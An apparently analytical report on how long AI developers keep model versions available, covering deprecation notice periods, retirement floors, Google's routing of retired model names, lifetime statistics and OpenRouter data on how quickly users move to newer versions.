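Rerouting makes short notice less disruptive because customers' software keeps working. The move from Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon should be easy, since both accept requests in the same format, although Carbon may use more tokens on hard tasks. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder. Google warned of several changes that could break existing programs, including new rules for how the model calls outside tools and new settings for how long it thinks. Customers had 29 days to adapt. Rerouting doesn't help researchers studying 2.5 Pro itself, because they lose access to the model either way.

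### What "not sooner than" guarantees

Developers sometimes publish the earliest date on which they might retire a version, long before they decide when to retire it. Anthropic gives such a date for every active Claude model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will retire "not sooner than" 9 November 2027, a year after its release, but it could stay in service for another two years after that date.

A floor works together with the minimum notice. If $F$ is the floor, $A$ the day the developer announces the retirement and $N$ the minimum notice, the retirement date $R$ must satisfy

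$$R \geq \max(F,\; A + N).$$

Anthropic has said it will not retire Claude Opus 4.6 before 5 February 2027. To retire it that day, Anthropic would have to announce the retirement by 7 December 2026, 60 days before. If it waits until March to make the announcement, customers are promised only the 60 days' notice. The same is already true of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose earliest retirement date passed on 15 October. Anthropic still lists that model as active and could announce its retirement at any time.

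Anthropic lists its retirement dates under the heading "Tentative retirement date", and they apply only to platforms it runs itself. OpenAI no longer publishes earliest retirement dates for its active models, so its customers can count on six months' notice of a shutdown. In June 2023, OpenAI said it would retire the first GPT-4 snapshot in June 2024 at the earliest. The snapshot kept working until 26 March 2026, 651 days after that earliest date.

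A customer who mistakes a floor for a shutdown date may migrate too early. One who has seen several floors pass may stop worrying too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its users reason to do both:

- In mid-2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions* gave 17 June 2026 as the model's retirement date.
- In December 2025, Google's *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese edition of its deprecations page for the Gemini API, gave June 2026 "at the earliest".
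- Google Cloud later changed its date to "not before October 16, 2026".
- On 3 August 2026, Google removed the shutdown date from its Gemini API documentation and stated that it had not announced one.
- On 18 September, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would keep serving them "until further notice".
- On 2 November, it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and on 1 December it began sending requests for them to other models.

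Google kept 2.5 Pro in service past both of its earliest retirement dates, the June one and the October one. It also kept to its September statement, because "until further notice" committed it only to giving notice. But it gave that notice just 45 days after the statement, and customers then had 29 days.

The shifting dates confused people trying to plan. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user mijoharas took the listed date for Gemini 2.5 to mean that Google had deprecated it, until another user quoted Google's note that such dates were the earliest possible. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a business preparing for the June date asked which model to move to, because the newer ones it had found were still previews. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer found no shutdown date on one Google site and 20 October 2026 on another.

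Floors also don't guarantee access for new users. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, c-endo reported an error when calling 2.5 Pro from a new project, while Google still listed 16 October as the model's shutdown date. The reply on Google's forum was that Google was limiting the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to keep enough computing capacity for existing work and new applications.

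### What can people do with the time?

A business first has to find out where it uses the old version. Anthropic lets customers download a breakdown of their usage by model, and OpenAI includes shutdown dates in the model list that software can request from its API. OpenAI advises running typical requests through both the old and the new model and comparing the answers, speed and cost. Two months is probably enough for a small program with good tests. It is tight for a company that has to repeat a formal approval process, and two weeks would barely give that company time to start.

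A drawback of longer notice periods is that the recommended replacement can change before they end. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 on 11 June 2026, before GPT-5.6 existed. By late summer it was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, and by November it had switched to GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had already started testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to choose between finishing that move and starting again. On 1 June, Google suggested Gemini 3.5 Flash to users of Gemini 2.0 Flash, then withdrew 3.5 Flash 129 days later, so customers who followed the suggestion had to move again.

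Moving to a new model is hardest for customers with fine-tuned models, which are copies trained further on a customer's own examples. OpenAI shuts down these copies along with the original model. According to a list a forum user compiled in July 2026, four remaining OpenAI text models are open to fine-tuning. All four will close on 14 January, and OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January. These customers can't retrain on a newer OpenAI model, so they have three months to rewrite their prompts for an ordinary model or find another supplier.

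The notice period is researchers' last chance to collect data from a model. They can finish comparisons, repeat old experiments and save the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. They are also much more likely to find rare faults if the period is long. If a team sends 10,000 prompts a day and one answer in a million has a certain serious fault, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 13% in 14 days, 45% in 60 days and 84% in 183 days. If the developer has closed the model to new users, only teams that have used it before can do this work.

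Saved answers from a retired model help only with questions that somebody thought to ask before the shutdown. On 14 October 2026, a user asked on OpenAI's forum for old outputs, logs and test results from the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and nobody had replied a month later. OpenAI had shut down the snapshot 25 months before the post, after giving 312 days' notice.

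## How long do versions stay available before they are shut down?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have typically kept a main version available for about 500 days. Of the 33 stable versions they released before December 2025, 32 lasted at least a year, and the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell short by five days. Google has kept its recent models available for much less time. It withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days and Gemini 3.5 Flash after 142, and it plans to withdraw Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December 2026, after 63 days.

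### Thirty-six service lives

The table covers every stable main version that has been retired or has a retirement date. Revised models that kept an old name, such as the June 2023 update to GPT-4, have their own rows because their weights were different. A version's time in service ends on the day its own weights become unavailable, even if its name still works.

| Developer | Version | Release | Retirement | Days |
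|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March snapshot | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 | 1,108 |
| | GPT-4, June snapshot | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 1,228 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 927 |
| | GPT-4o, May snapshot | 13 May 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 893 |
| | GPT-4o, August snapshot | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 (scheduled) | 891 |
| | GPT-4o, November snapshot | 20 Nov 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 (scheduled) | 785 |
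| | o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 675 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 (scheduled) | 640 |
| | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (scheduled) | 604 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (scheduled) | 491 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 (scheduled) | 504 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 14 Mar 2023 | 6 Nov 2024 | 603 |
| | Claude 1.3 | 18 Apr 2023 | 6 Nov 2024 | 568 |
| | Claude 2 | 11 Jul 2023 | 21 Jul 2025 | 741 |
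| | Claude 2.1 | 21 Nov 2023 | 21 Jul 2025 | 608 |
| | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 Mar 2024 | 21 Jul 2025 | 504 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 4 Mar 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 672 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 495 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 371 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 360 |
| | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 |
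| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 (scheduled) | 424 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13 Dec 2023 | 18 Feb 2025 | 433 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 365 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, revised | 24 Sep 2024 | 29 Sep 2025 | 370 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 481 |
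| | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 532 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 142 |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 56 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 (scheduled) | 63 |

The retirement dates come from the developers' pages, except for Google's December dates, which come from Releasebot. Google's API changelog does not list shutdown dates for both of the original Gemini 1.5 models, so their row uses Google's dates for its cloud platform.

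A few customers can keep using a model after these dates. OpenAI may sell businesses dedicated computing capacity to run a model it has shut down, and Anthropic has continued to offer some access to Claude 3 Opus.

### Previews and variants

| Model | Release | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | 319 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro preview | 5 Feb 2025 | 9 Dec 2025 | 307 |
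| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 137 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview | 3 Mar 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 7 Aug 2025 | 23 Jul 2026 | 350 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 13 Nov 2025 | 23 Jul 2026 | 252 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 11 Dec 2025 | 10 Aug 2026 | 242 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3 Mar 2026 | 10 Aug 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 24 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 (scheduled) | 401 |
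| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 Mar 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 (scheduled) | 380 |

All five previews ended within a year. The Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview was available for the shortest time, but a stable model of the same name was already available when it shut down. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro never had a stable release, so anyone studying them had only 137 and 111 days, respectively.

The Chat models in the API were the versions that OpenAI used for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. The standard GPT-5 will outlast GPT-5 Chat by 141 days. Someone studying how ChatGPT talked to its users would therefore have had less time than the GPT-5 row in the main table suggests.

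### Have lifetimes become shorter?

The next table gives the median service life by year of release, with the number of versions in brackets. It includes scheduled retirements but leaves out versions with no end date.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,168 (2) | 891 (5) | 554 (4 of 5) | No end dates yet (0 of 6) |
| Anthropic | 606 (4) | 500 (4) | 389 (6) | No end dates yet (0 of 11) |
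| Google | 433 (1) | 368 (4) | 532 (3) | 63 (3 of 8) |

The median time OpenAI keeps a version available has roughly halved since 2023, partly because it shuts models down in batches. On 23 October 2026 it shut down four main versions, aged 1,228, 927, 893 and 675 days. Their ages differ only because they were released on different dates. A company that kept every model for years and then shut them all down on one day would show the same downward trend, without having decided to give newer models less time.

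The age of the oldest main version still available avoids this problem, and it shows that OpenAI is keeping its models for less time. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI's customers could still use all twelve stable main versions it had released from March 2023 to December 2025, including the original GPT-4, which was 1,107 days old. By 2 April 2027, only GPT-5.2 will be left of the twelve, at 477 days old.

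GPT-5.2 is also the only main version of 2025 without a shutdown date. If OpenAI gives the promised six months' notice, it cannot shut GPT-5.2 down before June 2027, when the model will be 542 days old. The median lifetime of all five main versions of 2025 would then be between 542 and 604 days. The lifetimes of OpenAI's models may already have stopped falling, since GPT-5.1 is due to last 13 days longer than GPT-5. However, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from March 2026, will last only 380 days.

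The lifetimes of Anthropic's models fell earlier and then levelled off. Claude 2 lasted more than two years, but seven consecutive versions, starting with the revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, have had lifetimes of 360 to 427 days. The two most recent have the longest lifetimes because Anthropic now announces deprecations later. It deprecated Opus 4.1 at 304 days and retired it exactly one year after release. It deprecated Sonnet 4.5 at 366 days and Opus 4.5 at 364, and the notice period extended both lifetimes to about 14 months. If Anthropic does the same with Claude Opus 4.6, it will retire that model in early April 2027, two months after the earliest possible retirement date.

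Google Cloud kept successive Gemini versions available for longer. It retired the Gemini 1.5 models exactly a year after release and planned to do the same with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February 2026, but it postponed that retirement twice and shut the model down on 1 June, 116 days later than first planned. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed available for a year and 167 days. When it was retired, the age of Google's oldest stable main version fell from 531 days on 30 November 2026 to 133 days the next day, when Gemini 3.6 Flash became the oldest.

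There is little evidence for Google's change, only three models withdrawn on two dates. Age alone does not explain which models Google withdrew, because it withdrew 3.7 Flash but kept the older 3.6 Flash. The trends for the other companies also rest on fewer decisions than the tables suggest, because all 36 service lives end on only 21 dates, five of them OpenAI's.

The companies also differ in how soon they could shut down their newest models. Anthropic has set the earliest retirement date for each of its 2026 main versions at one year after release. OpenAI allows at least six months between deprecation and shutdown, so GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, should last at least 201 days even if OpenAI had deprecated it on 6 December. Google makes no comparable promise for stable Gemini models.

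### Including the versions still in service

The Google median of 63 days for 2026 is too low because it covers only the three versions with end dates. Google released five other stable main versions that year, and all five are still running. The Kaplan–Meier method, described earlier, can include them by counting each one up to its present age.

Suppose that Google withdraws Argon on 15 December as planned and makes no other changes. On 16 December, the eight versions will look like this:

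| Version | Age on 16 December 2026, or at its end | State |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28 | In service |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 34 | In service |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 36 | In service |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56 | Ended |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63 | Ended |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 105 | In service |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 142 | Ended |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 148 | In service |

The first ending comes at 56 days. Neon, Hydrogen and Carbon are too young to show whether they would survive that long, which leaves five versions, and four of them lived past day 56. Four reached day 63, and three lived past it. Only 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash reached day 142, and one of those survived. The estimated chance that a stable Gemini model from 2026 lasts more than 142 days is

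$$\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.30.$$

The estimated median life of a version is 142 days, the first day on which its estimated chance of still being available falls below one half. This is more than twice the median of 63 days for only the versions that have already been shut down.

With so few versions, a single model can greatly change the estimate. On 6 December, 3.6 Flash is 138 days old, four days too young to count in the last comparison, at 142 days. That leaves only 3.5 Flash, which was shut down at that age, so the estimated chance of lasting more than 142 days is zero. Ten days later, the estimate would be 30%, even though another model would have been shut down in the meantime.

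Larger samples give steadier estimates but can hide differences between companies and periods. The three developers have released 59 stable main versions since March 2023, counting revised models separately. Based on the status of all 59 on 6 December, the method gives a 93% chance that a version lasts at least a year. That figure is a poor guide for a customer choosing a new Gemini model, because it comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic models and from older Gemini models, which Google kept available for much longer than its recent ones.

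### Two ways for a model to end

Anthropic's API returns a 404 ("not found") error for requests to a retired Claude model. OpenAI's API also stops accepting requests for a model after its shutdown. In both cases, the customer's records show when the model became unavailable.

Google used to end most stable models in a similar way. Since October 2026 it has used automatic routing for every stable main model it has withdrawn:

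| Name in the customer's program | Model that answers | Starting |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8 October 2026 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 October 2026 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 December 2026 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1 December 2026 |
| gemini-4-argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 15 December 2026 (scheduled) |

Google now sends requests for gemini-3.7-flash and gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers pay the rates of the model that answers, so a change in the bill may be the first sign of the switch. Argon's users will not see a change in rates, because Google charges the same for Argon and Carbon.

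Google first tried redirecting model names to newer models with its previews. It released the preview gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on 4 April 2025, pointed that name at a newer preview on 6 May, and pointed it at the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro on 26 June. Google then scheduled the name to stop working on 2 December. Over those 242 days, the name led to three models, and it led to the original for only the first 32 days. Customers of other companies would normally take the date in the name to mean that the model behind it would not change.

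### A name can outlive its model

Gemini 3.7 Flash shows how much routing can distort a measured lifetime. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google's documentation gave no shutdown date when the model came out. The Gemini API stopped using its weights 56 days later. A monitoring program that sent a daily request to gemini-3.7-flash until it received an error would still have received none by 6 December. It would have recorded a lifetime of 115 days by then, about twice the real figure, and the count would keep rising.

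The same will happen with Argon. If Google leaves the routing in place, the name will have been in use for 92 days by 13 January 2027, but the model itself will have served requests for only 63. Estimating survival from names would put the chance of lasting more than 142 days at 100% instead of 30%, because all eight of Google's stable main names from 2026 would still be working on 16 December.

Routing can also spoil a safety study without anyone noticing. Suppose a team asked gemini-3.7-flash the same questions every month, starting in August. The August and September answers would come from 3.7 Flash, but those from mid-October onwards would come from 3.8 Flash. If the later answers were more dangerous, the team might wrongly conclude that 3.7 Flash had got worse. A similar study of a Claude model would stop when the model was retired.

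A Gemini model withdrawn from one platform may still be running on another. Google Cloud listed 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November, so they lasted at least 181 and 95 days there, respectively. On 19 October, 11 days after the Gemini API stopped using 3.5 Flash, Google Cloud made fine-tuning for that model generally available.

### Mistakes and gaps in the records

Some errors in the public records are large enough to change a lifetime by months:

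- **Two shutdown dates for one model.** OpenAI's summer 2026 list put gpt-4-1106-preview, the first preview of GPT-4 Turbo, among the models shut down on 26 March 2026 and among those due to close on 23 October. The preview lasted either 871 days or 1,082. March is more likely, because the list records it as a shutdown that had already happened, while October was still to come. A dated text-to-speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, has the same problem, with dates of 23 July 2026 and 6 January 2027.
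- **Old entries left in place.** The same OpenAI list still said in one section that the first GPT-4 snapshot would close on 13 June 2024 "at earliest", and in another that it had closed in March 2026. A program that collected the first date would give the model 457 days instead of 1,108.
- **Several models under one name.** The tracker endoflife.date has a single entry for GPT-4o, from May 2024 to January 2027. That makes 976 days, but no GPT-4o snapshot in the main table lasts more than 893. Its entry for GPT-3.5 Turbo covers 1,332 days, although OpenAI shut down the first snapshot after 562.
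- **Wrong starting dates.** The tracker starts GPT-4 Turbo's life at its preview, which adds 155 days. Its wrong date for GPT-5 Pro, mentioned earlier, stretches a scheduled life of 431 days to 491.
- **Late entries.** Google's documentation gives 28 July 2026 as the shutdown date for a Gemini 2.5 preview that operates a computer. Tech Dev Notes logged that entry on 1 October, 65 days after the event.

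Google's records also don't show who could use a model near the end of its life. By 18 September 2026 at the latest, new customers could no longer start using Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was available to them for at most 458 days, compared with 532 for existing customers. When c-endo tried to use it from a new project, the request returned the same 404 code that a retired model would. An outside researcher who got that code might reasonably have recorded the model as retired while existing customers were still using it.

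A developer wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that Google had also told cloud customers the model would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026. Google Cloud's May lifecycle terms did not include that stage. Anyone compiling cloud lifetimes would need to check whether ordinary customers could still use a model in extended access before deciding whether its service life had ended.

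## How quickly do users move to newer versions?

Customers of OpenRouter, the main public source of usage data, can move most of a version's traffic elsewhere within two months of its successor's release. A leading version probably carries a substantial share of traffic there for about four months after its release, although developers have typically kept such versions available for about 500 days. Some old versions still handle large numbers of requests. Much less evidence is available about ChatGPT users and large companies.

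### What OpenRouter counts

The aggregator OpenRouter offers hundreds of models and charges a fee of about 5% on what customers spend. Every model accepts requests in the same format, so customers can often try a new version by changing only the model name in their program.

OpenRouter ranks models by the total number of tokens, or word fragments, in requests and replies, so one request containing a long document can count as much as a thousand short questions. According to its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), the totals do not measure users, requests or spending, and they exclude requests that customers keep private. OpenRouter also warns against comparing counts across developers, because each splits text into tokens differently. Comparing two versions from the same developer is safer, unless the developer changed its method between them.

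The rankings exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT, the Claude app or similar products, and every business that buys directly from a model developer or a cloud company. They also exclude models that people run on their own computers, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and in late 2025 they used nearly half of their tokens for programming.

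OpenRouter also handles much less traffic than the biggest developers. According to a16z's *State of AI* (2025), it handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion a day that October. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models faster than most users, since easy switching is part of what they pay for.

### What happens when a new version comes out?

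*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily usage figures for 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025. It compares usage before and after three releases: Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February and Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. Usage of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks, although usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing at a slower pace. The evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro is the weakest because customers could use only a free version with strict limits for most of the period.

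The releases had different effects on older models. Usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as customers adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while usage of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook every model Fradkin compared it with, yet none of them, including its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed a drop in traffic when it arrived.

OpenRouter's growth helps explain how that could happen. Its total traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during those three months. A model that kept all its customers and had steady traffic would still have lost about four-fifths of its share.

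*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to December 2025. For six releases, it plots OpenRouter usage of the new model and the five most popular existing models, from 20 days before the release to 20 days after.

| New version | What happened to other models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much traffic as the new version gained |
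| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new version gained, but kept substantial traffic |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear losses |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Few or no visible losses |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No visible losses |

Sonnet customers may switch readily because they save no money by staying on an older version. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and most developers keep an old version at its launch price when a better one comes out.

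Low prices and distribution deals can also speed up adoption. Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model from Elon Musk's company xAI, won a very large share within a week in August 2025. xAI had subsidised the price and made deals with programming apps, including Roo Code, which offered the model free.

Other events at the same time can distort these before-and-after comparisons. If a large app joined OpenRouter in the week of a release, for example, its traffic could be mistaken for enthusiasm for the new model. The 20-day window is also too short to show what customers who stayed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did later.

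### How quickly do the leaders change?

The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the same ten accounted for about 30% in September and about 20% four months before the paper. None of them had yet been released in February.

These figures are more useful for measuring how quickly new models gain usage than how quickly older ones lose it. Any list of today's leaders will show rapid growth when traced backwards, because models get onto the list by gaining usage. To measure how long models stay in use, an analyst would start with February's leaders and track their usage from then on.

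The paper does this for a few models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the leaders in early and mid-2025, but by December, ten months after its release, its share was negligible. Google kept it available for almost another six months. The paper describes Gemini 2.5 in the same way, although users in some of Google's strongest categories had only recently adopted it. Those categories are much smaller than programming, so a model can lead in several of them and still have a small share of the total.

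Programmers moved to new versions fastest. Their most-used model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. Customers using models for trivia or marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model. A better model makes much more difference to someone whose code keeps failing than to someone writing quiz questions.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that models stay at the "economic frontier" for only a few months. The passage draws on Demirer and colleagues, so it is not separate evidence. It also defines the frontier by quality and price, not by usage, so a model can leave the frontier when a cheaper rival appears without immediately losing any customers.

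The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, calculates that the leading frontier model keeps its place in benchmark rankings for an average of 41 days. But among the top models on OpenRouter, about 84% of tokens went to models below the state of the art between November 2025 and May 2026, according to Tunguz's *Model Release Exhaustion* (2026).

### The users who stay

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used OpenRouter's internal records to follow users over time instead of only adding up tokens. They grouped each model's users into cohorts by the month they started using it, then measured how many were active in later months. If 1,000 people started in May and 400 of them used the model in October, the cohort's retention at month five would be 40%. People who left and came back counted as active again, so retention could rise.

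Most cohorts shrank quickly. Two exceptions were the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. About 40% of them were still active at month five. Retention was much lower in later cohorts for the same models. GPT-4o mini had one loyal cohort, from its launch month of July 2024, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had none. Some DeepSeek users left and then returned, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

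The study compares the loyal cohorts to Cinderella and her glass slipper. It suggests that a new model is sometimes the first to do a job a customer needs, and the customer then builds software around it and has little reason to move. This is plausible, but the study was done without access to the text of requests, so it could not establish why anyone stayed. People who try a model in its first weeks may be more committed users in general, and a forgotten program that keeps sending requests would also look loyal.

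The 40% figure is also weaker evidence of resistance to newer versions than it seems. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May, so the May cohort started using it in its first ten days. By October, five months later, Sonnet 4.5 had been out for only about a month. Google previewed Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, in the Gemini cohort's fifth month. For most of the period, neither cohort had a newer version in the same line to move to, yet more than half of each cohort stopped using its model.

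Retention also does not measure traffic. A developer who moved 95% of their work to Sonnet 4.5 but kept one small program on Sonnet 4 would still count as an active Sonnet 4 user. A version could therefore keep 40% of its first users while losing nearly all of its token traffic.

The authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Three of the five work for OpenRouter, which earns more when customers use many models through its platform, and the other two work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. They recommend retention to investors as perhaps the best sign of a lasting advantage, and a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* uses the same idea to explain why some AI products keep their customers. These interests are no reason to reject the numbers, but outsiders cannot easily check them because OpenRouter does not publish its users' histories.

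Even in the best cohorts, retention looks low compared with other software. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz assumes that business software companies keep roughly 90% of their customers over five months, and he puts retention for AI models between the high single digits and about 40%. His upper figure probably comes from the OpenRouter study, because he uses that study's term for the loyal groups.

### How GPT-5.6 Luna lost its traffic

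OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 July 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. OpenRouter's early September rankings show where the older model stood two weeks before GPT-6 Luna came out, and its rankings from about 9 November show the situation seven weeks after.

| | Week to 9 September | Week to about 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.9 trillion tokens | Below 4.39 trillion |
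| GPT-6 Luna | Not yet released | 7.1 trillion |
| Ten most-used models combined | 80.1 trillion | 136.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.6 Luna compared with that total | 16.1% | Below 3.2% |

The November figure for GPT-5.6 Luna is an upper limit, because the model had dropped out of the top ten and the tenth-place model had 4.39 trillion tokens. Luna's traffic had therefore fallen by at least 66% in two months. Relative to the top ten's combined traffic, the fall was larger, at least 80%, because other models, especially DeepSeek's, had grown so much.

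In September, the older Luna model alone handled 12.9 trillion tokens a week. In November, it and GPT-6 Luna together handled less than 11.5 trillion. At least 1.4 trillion tokens a week had therefore moved to other models or disappeared.

GPT-6 Luna approached its later level of use faster than Claude Opus 5.5, which was released on the same day. In the 30 days to about 9 November, GPT-6 Luna handled 33.1 trillion tokens, 115% more than in the previous 30 days. The earlier total was therefore about 15.4 trillion, all from the model's first 19 days. Its average rose from 5.7 trillion tokens a week in those 19 days to 7.7 trillion over the following month. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 2.9 trillion a week to 6.9 trillion.

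DeepSeek's models followed a similar course. The snapshot of DeepSeek V4 Flash dated 31 July 2026 handled 12.3 trillion tokens in the week to 9 September. A snapshot of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is dated 10 September. By early November the July snapshot had also left the top ten, and its weekly token volume had fallen by at least 64%.

Usage of Tencent's models shifted even faster. In the week to about 9 November, Tencent's Hy4 entered the rankings in third place, with 16 trillion tokens. The preview of Hy4 had averaged at least 7.8 trillion a week over the previous 23 days, but it was missing from that week's top ten. A change this sudden suggests that Tencent closed the preview or that someone redirected its traffic, because thousands of customers are unlikely to have all decided to switch in the same few days.

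A company's new model doesn't necessarily take traffic from an older one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and an unofficial copy of OpenRouter's rankings from about a week later lists it at 750 billion tokens. Opus 5.5 had 6.98 trillion in the same week, slightly more than the week before. Fable 5.2 was more likely to draw customers from Fable 5.1, the previous model in its line.

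### Old versions that keep their traffic

Claude Sonnet 4.5 retained its usage much better than GPT-5.6 Luna, at least at first. An OpenRouter ranking from the winter of 2025–26, before the release of Opus 4.6, listed it at 552 billion tokens a week. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, but in late February Sonnet 4.5 still ranked ahead of it on OpenRouter, with 509 billion tokens to 448 billion.

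The earlier ranking has no exact date, so Sonnet 4.5's traffic may have risen further before it fell. Still, many Sonnet 4.5 customers clearly did not switch in the first week. By about late April, Sonnet 4.6's traffic had tripled to 1.35 trillion tokens a week, according to a copy of the rankings from OpenRouter (2026).

Usage of Opus 4.6 may have held up just as well. The model processed 629 billion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late February. An undated copy of OpenRouter's page for the model lists 526 billion. The copy is probably from late May, more than a month after the release of Opus 4.7. If that date is right, Opus 4.6's weekly traffic was still 84% of its February level. Its share of all OpenRouter traffic would have fallen much further, because the total nearly tripled between March and June.

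Old versions look even more important when usage is counted in requests instead of tokens. OpenRouter publishes request counts by length, and the table below covers the shortest band listed, around 10,000 tokens, for the week beginning 2 November 2026.

| DeepSeek Flash snapshot | Requests in that band |
|---|---|
| V4, 23 April | 210 million |
| V4, 31 July | 199 million |
| V4.1, 10 September | 213 million |
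| V4.1, 17 October | 252 million |

The three older snapshots handled 71% of these requests. The October snapshot processed the most tokens, with 55.4 trillion a week across all request lengths, compared with 17.5 trillion for the September snapshot and less than 4.39 trillion for each of the other two. Customers with very long requests had apparently moved to the newest snapshot, while many programs that send short requests had stayed on older ones. About three weeks after the date in Jev 1.14's name, that model had 342 million requests in the same band, while its predecessor, Jev 1.13, had 636 million.

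For someone looking for harmful conversations, the number of requests may matter more than the number of tokens. A single programming task can use millions of tokens, while a dangerous answer to a medical question may take a few hundred. The DeepSeek figures may not apply to Claude or GPT models, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and other companies can keep running an old snapshot for as long as customers want it.

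Traffic can be tiny near the end of a version's life. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some OpenRouter customers were still paying about $34 per million tokens for GPT-4 in 2025, when its usage was about one two-thousandth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. They suggest that customers were saving GPT-4 for their most demanding work. Old software that nobody had updated seems a likelier explanation, since Demirer and colleagues found that models of GPT-4's ability had become about a thousand times cheaper in two years.

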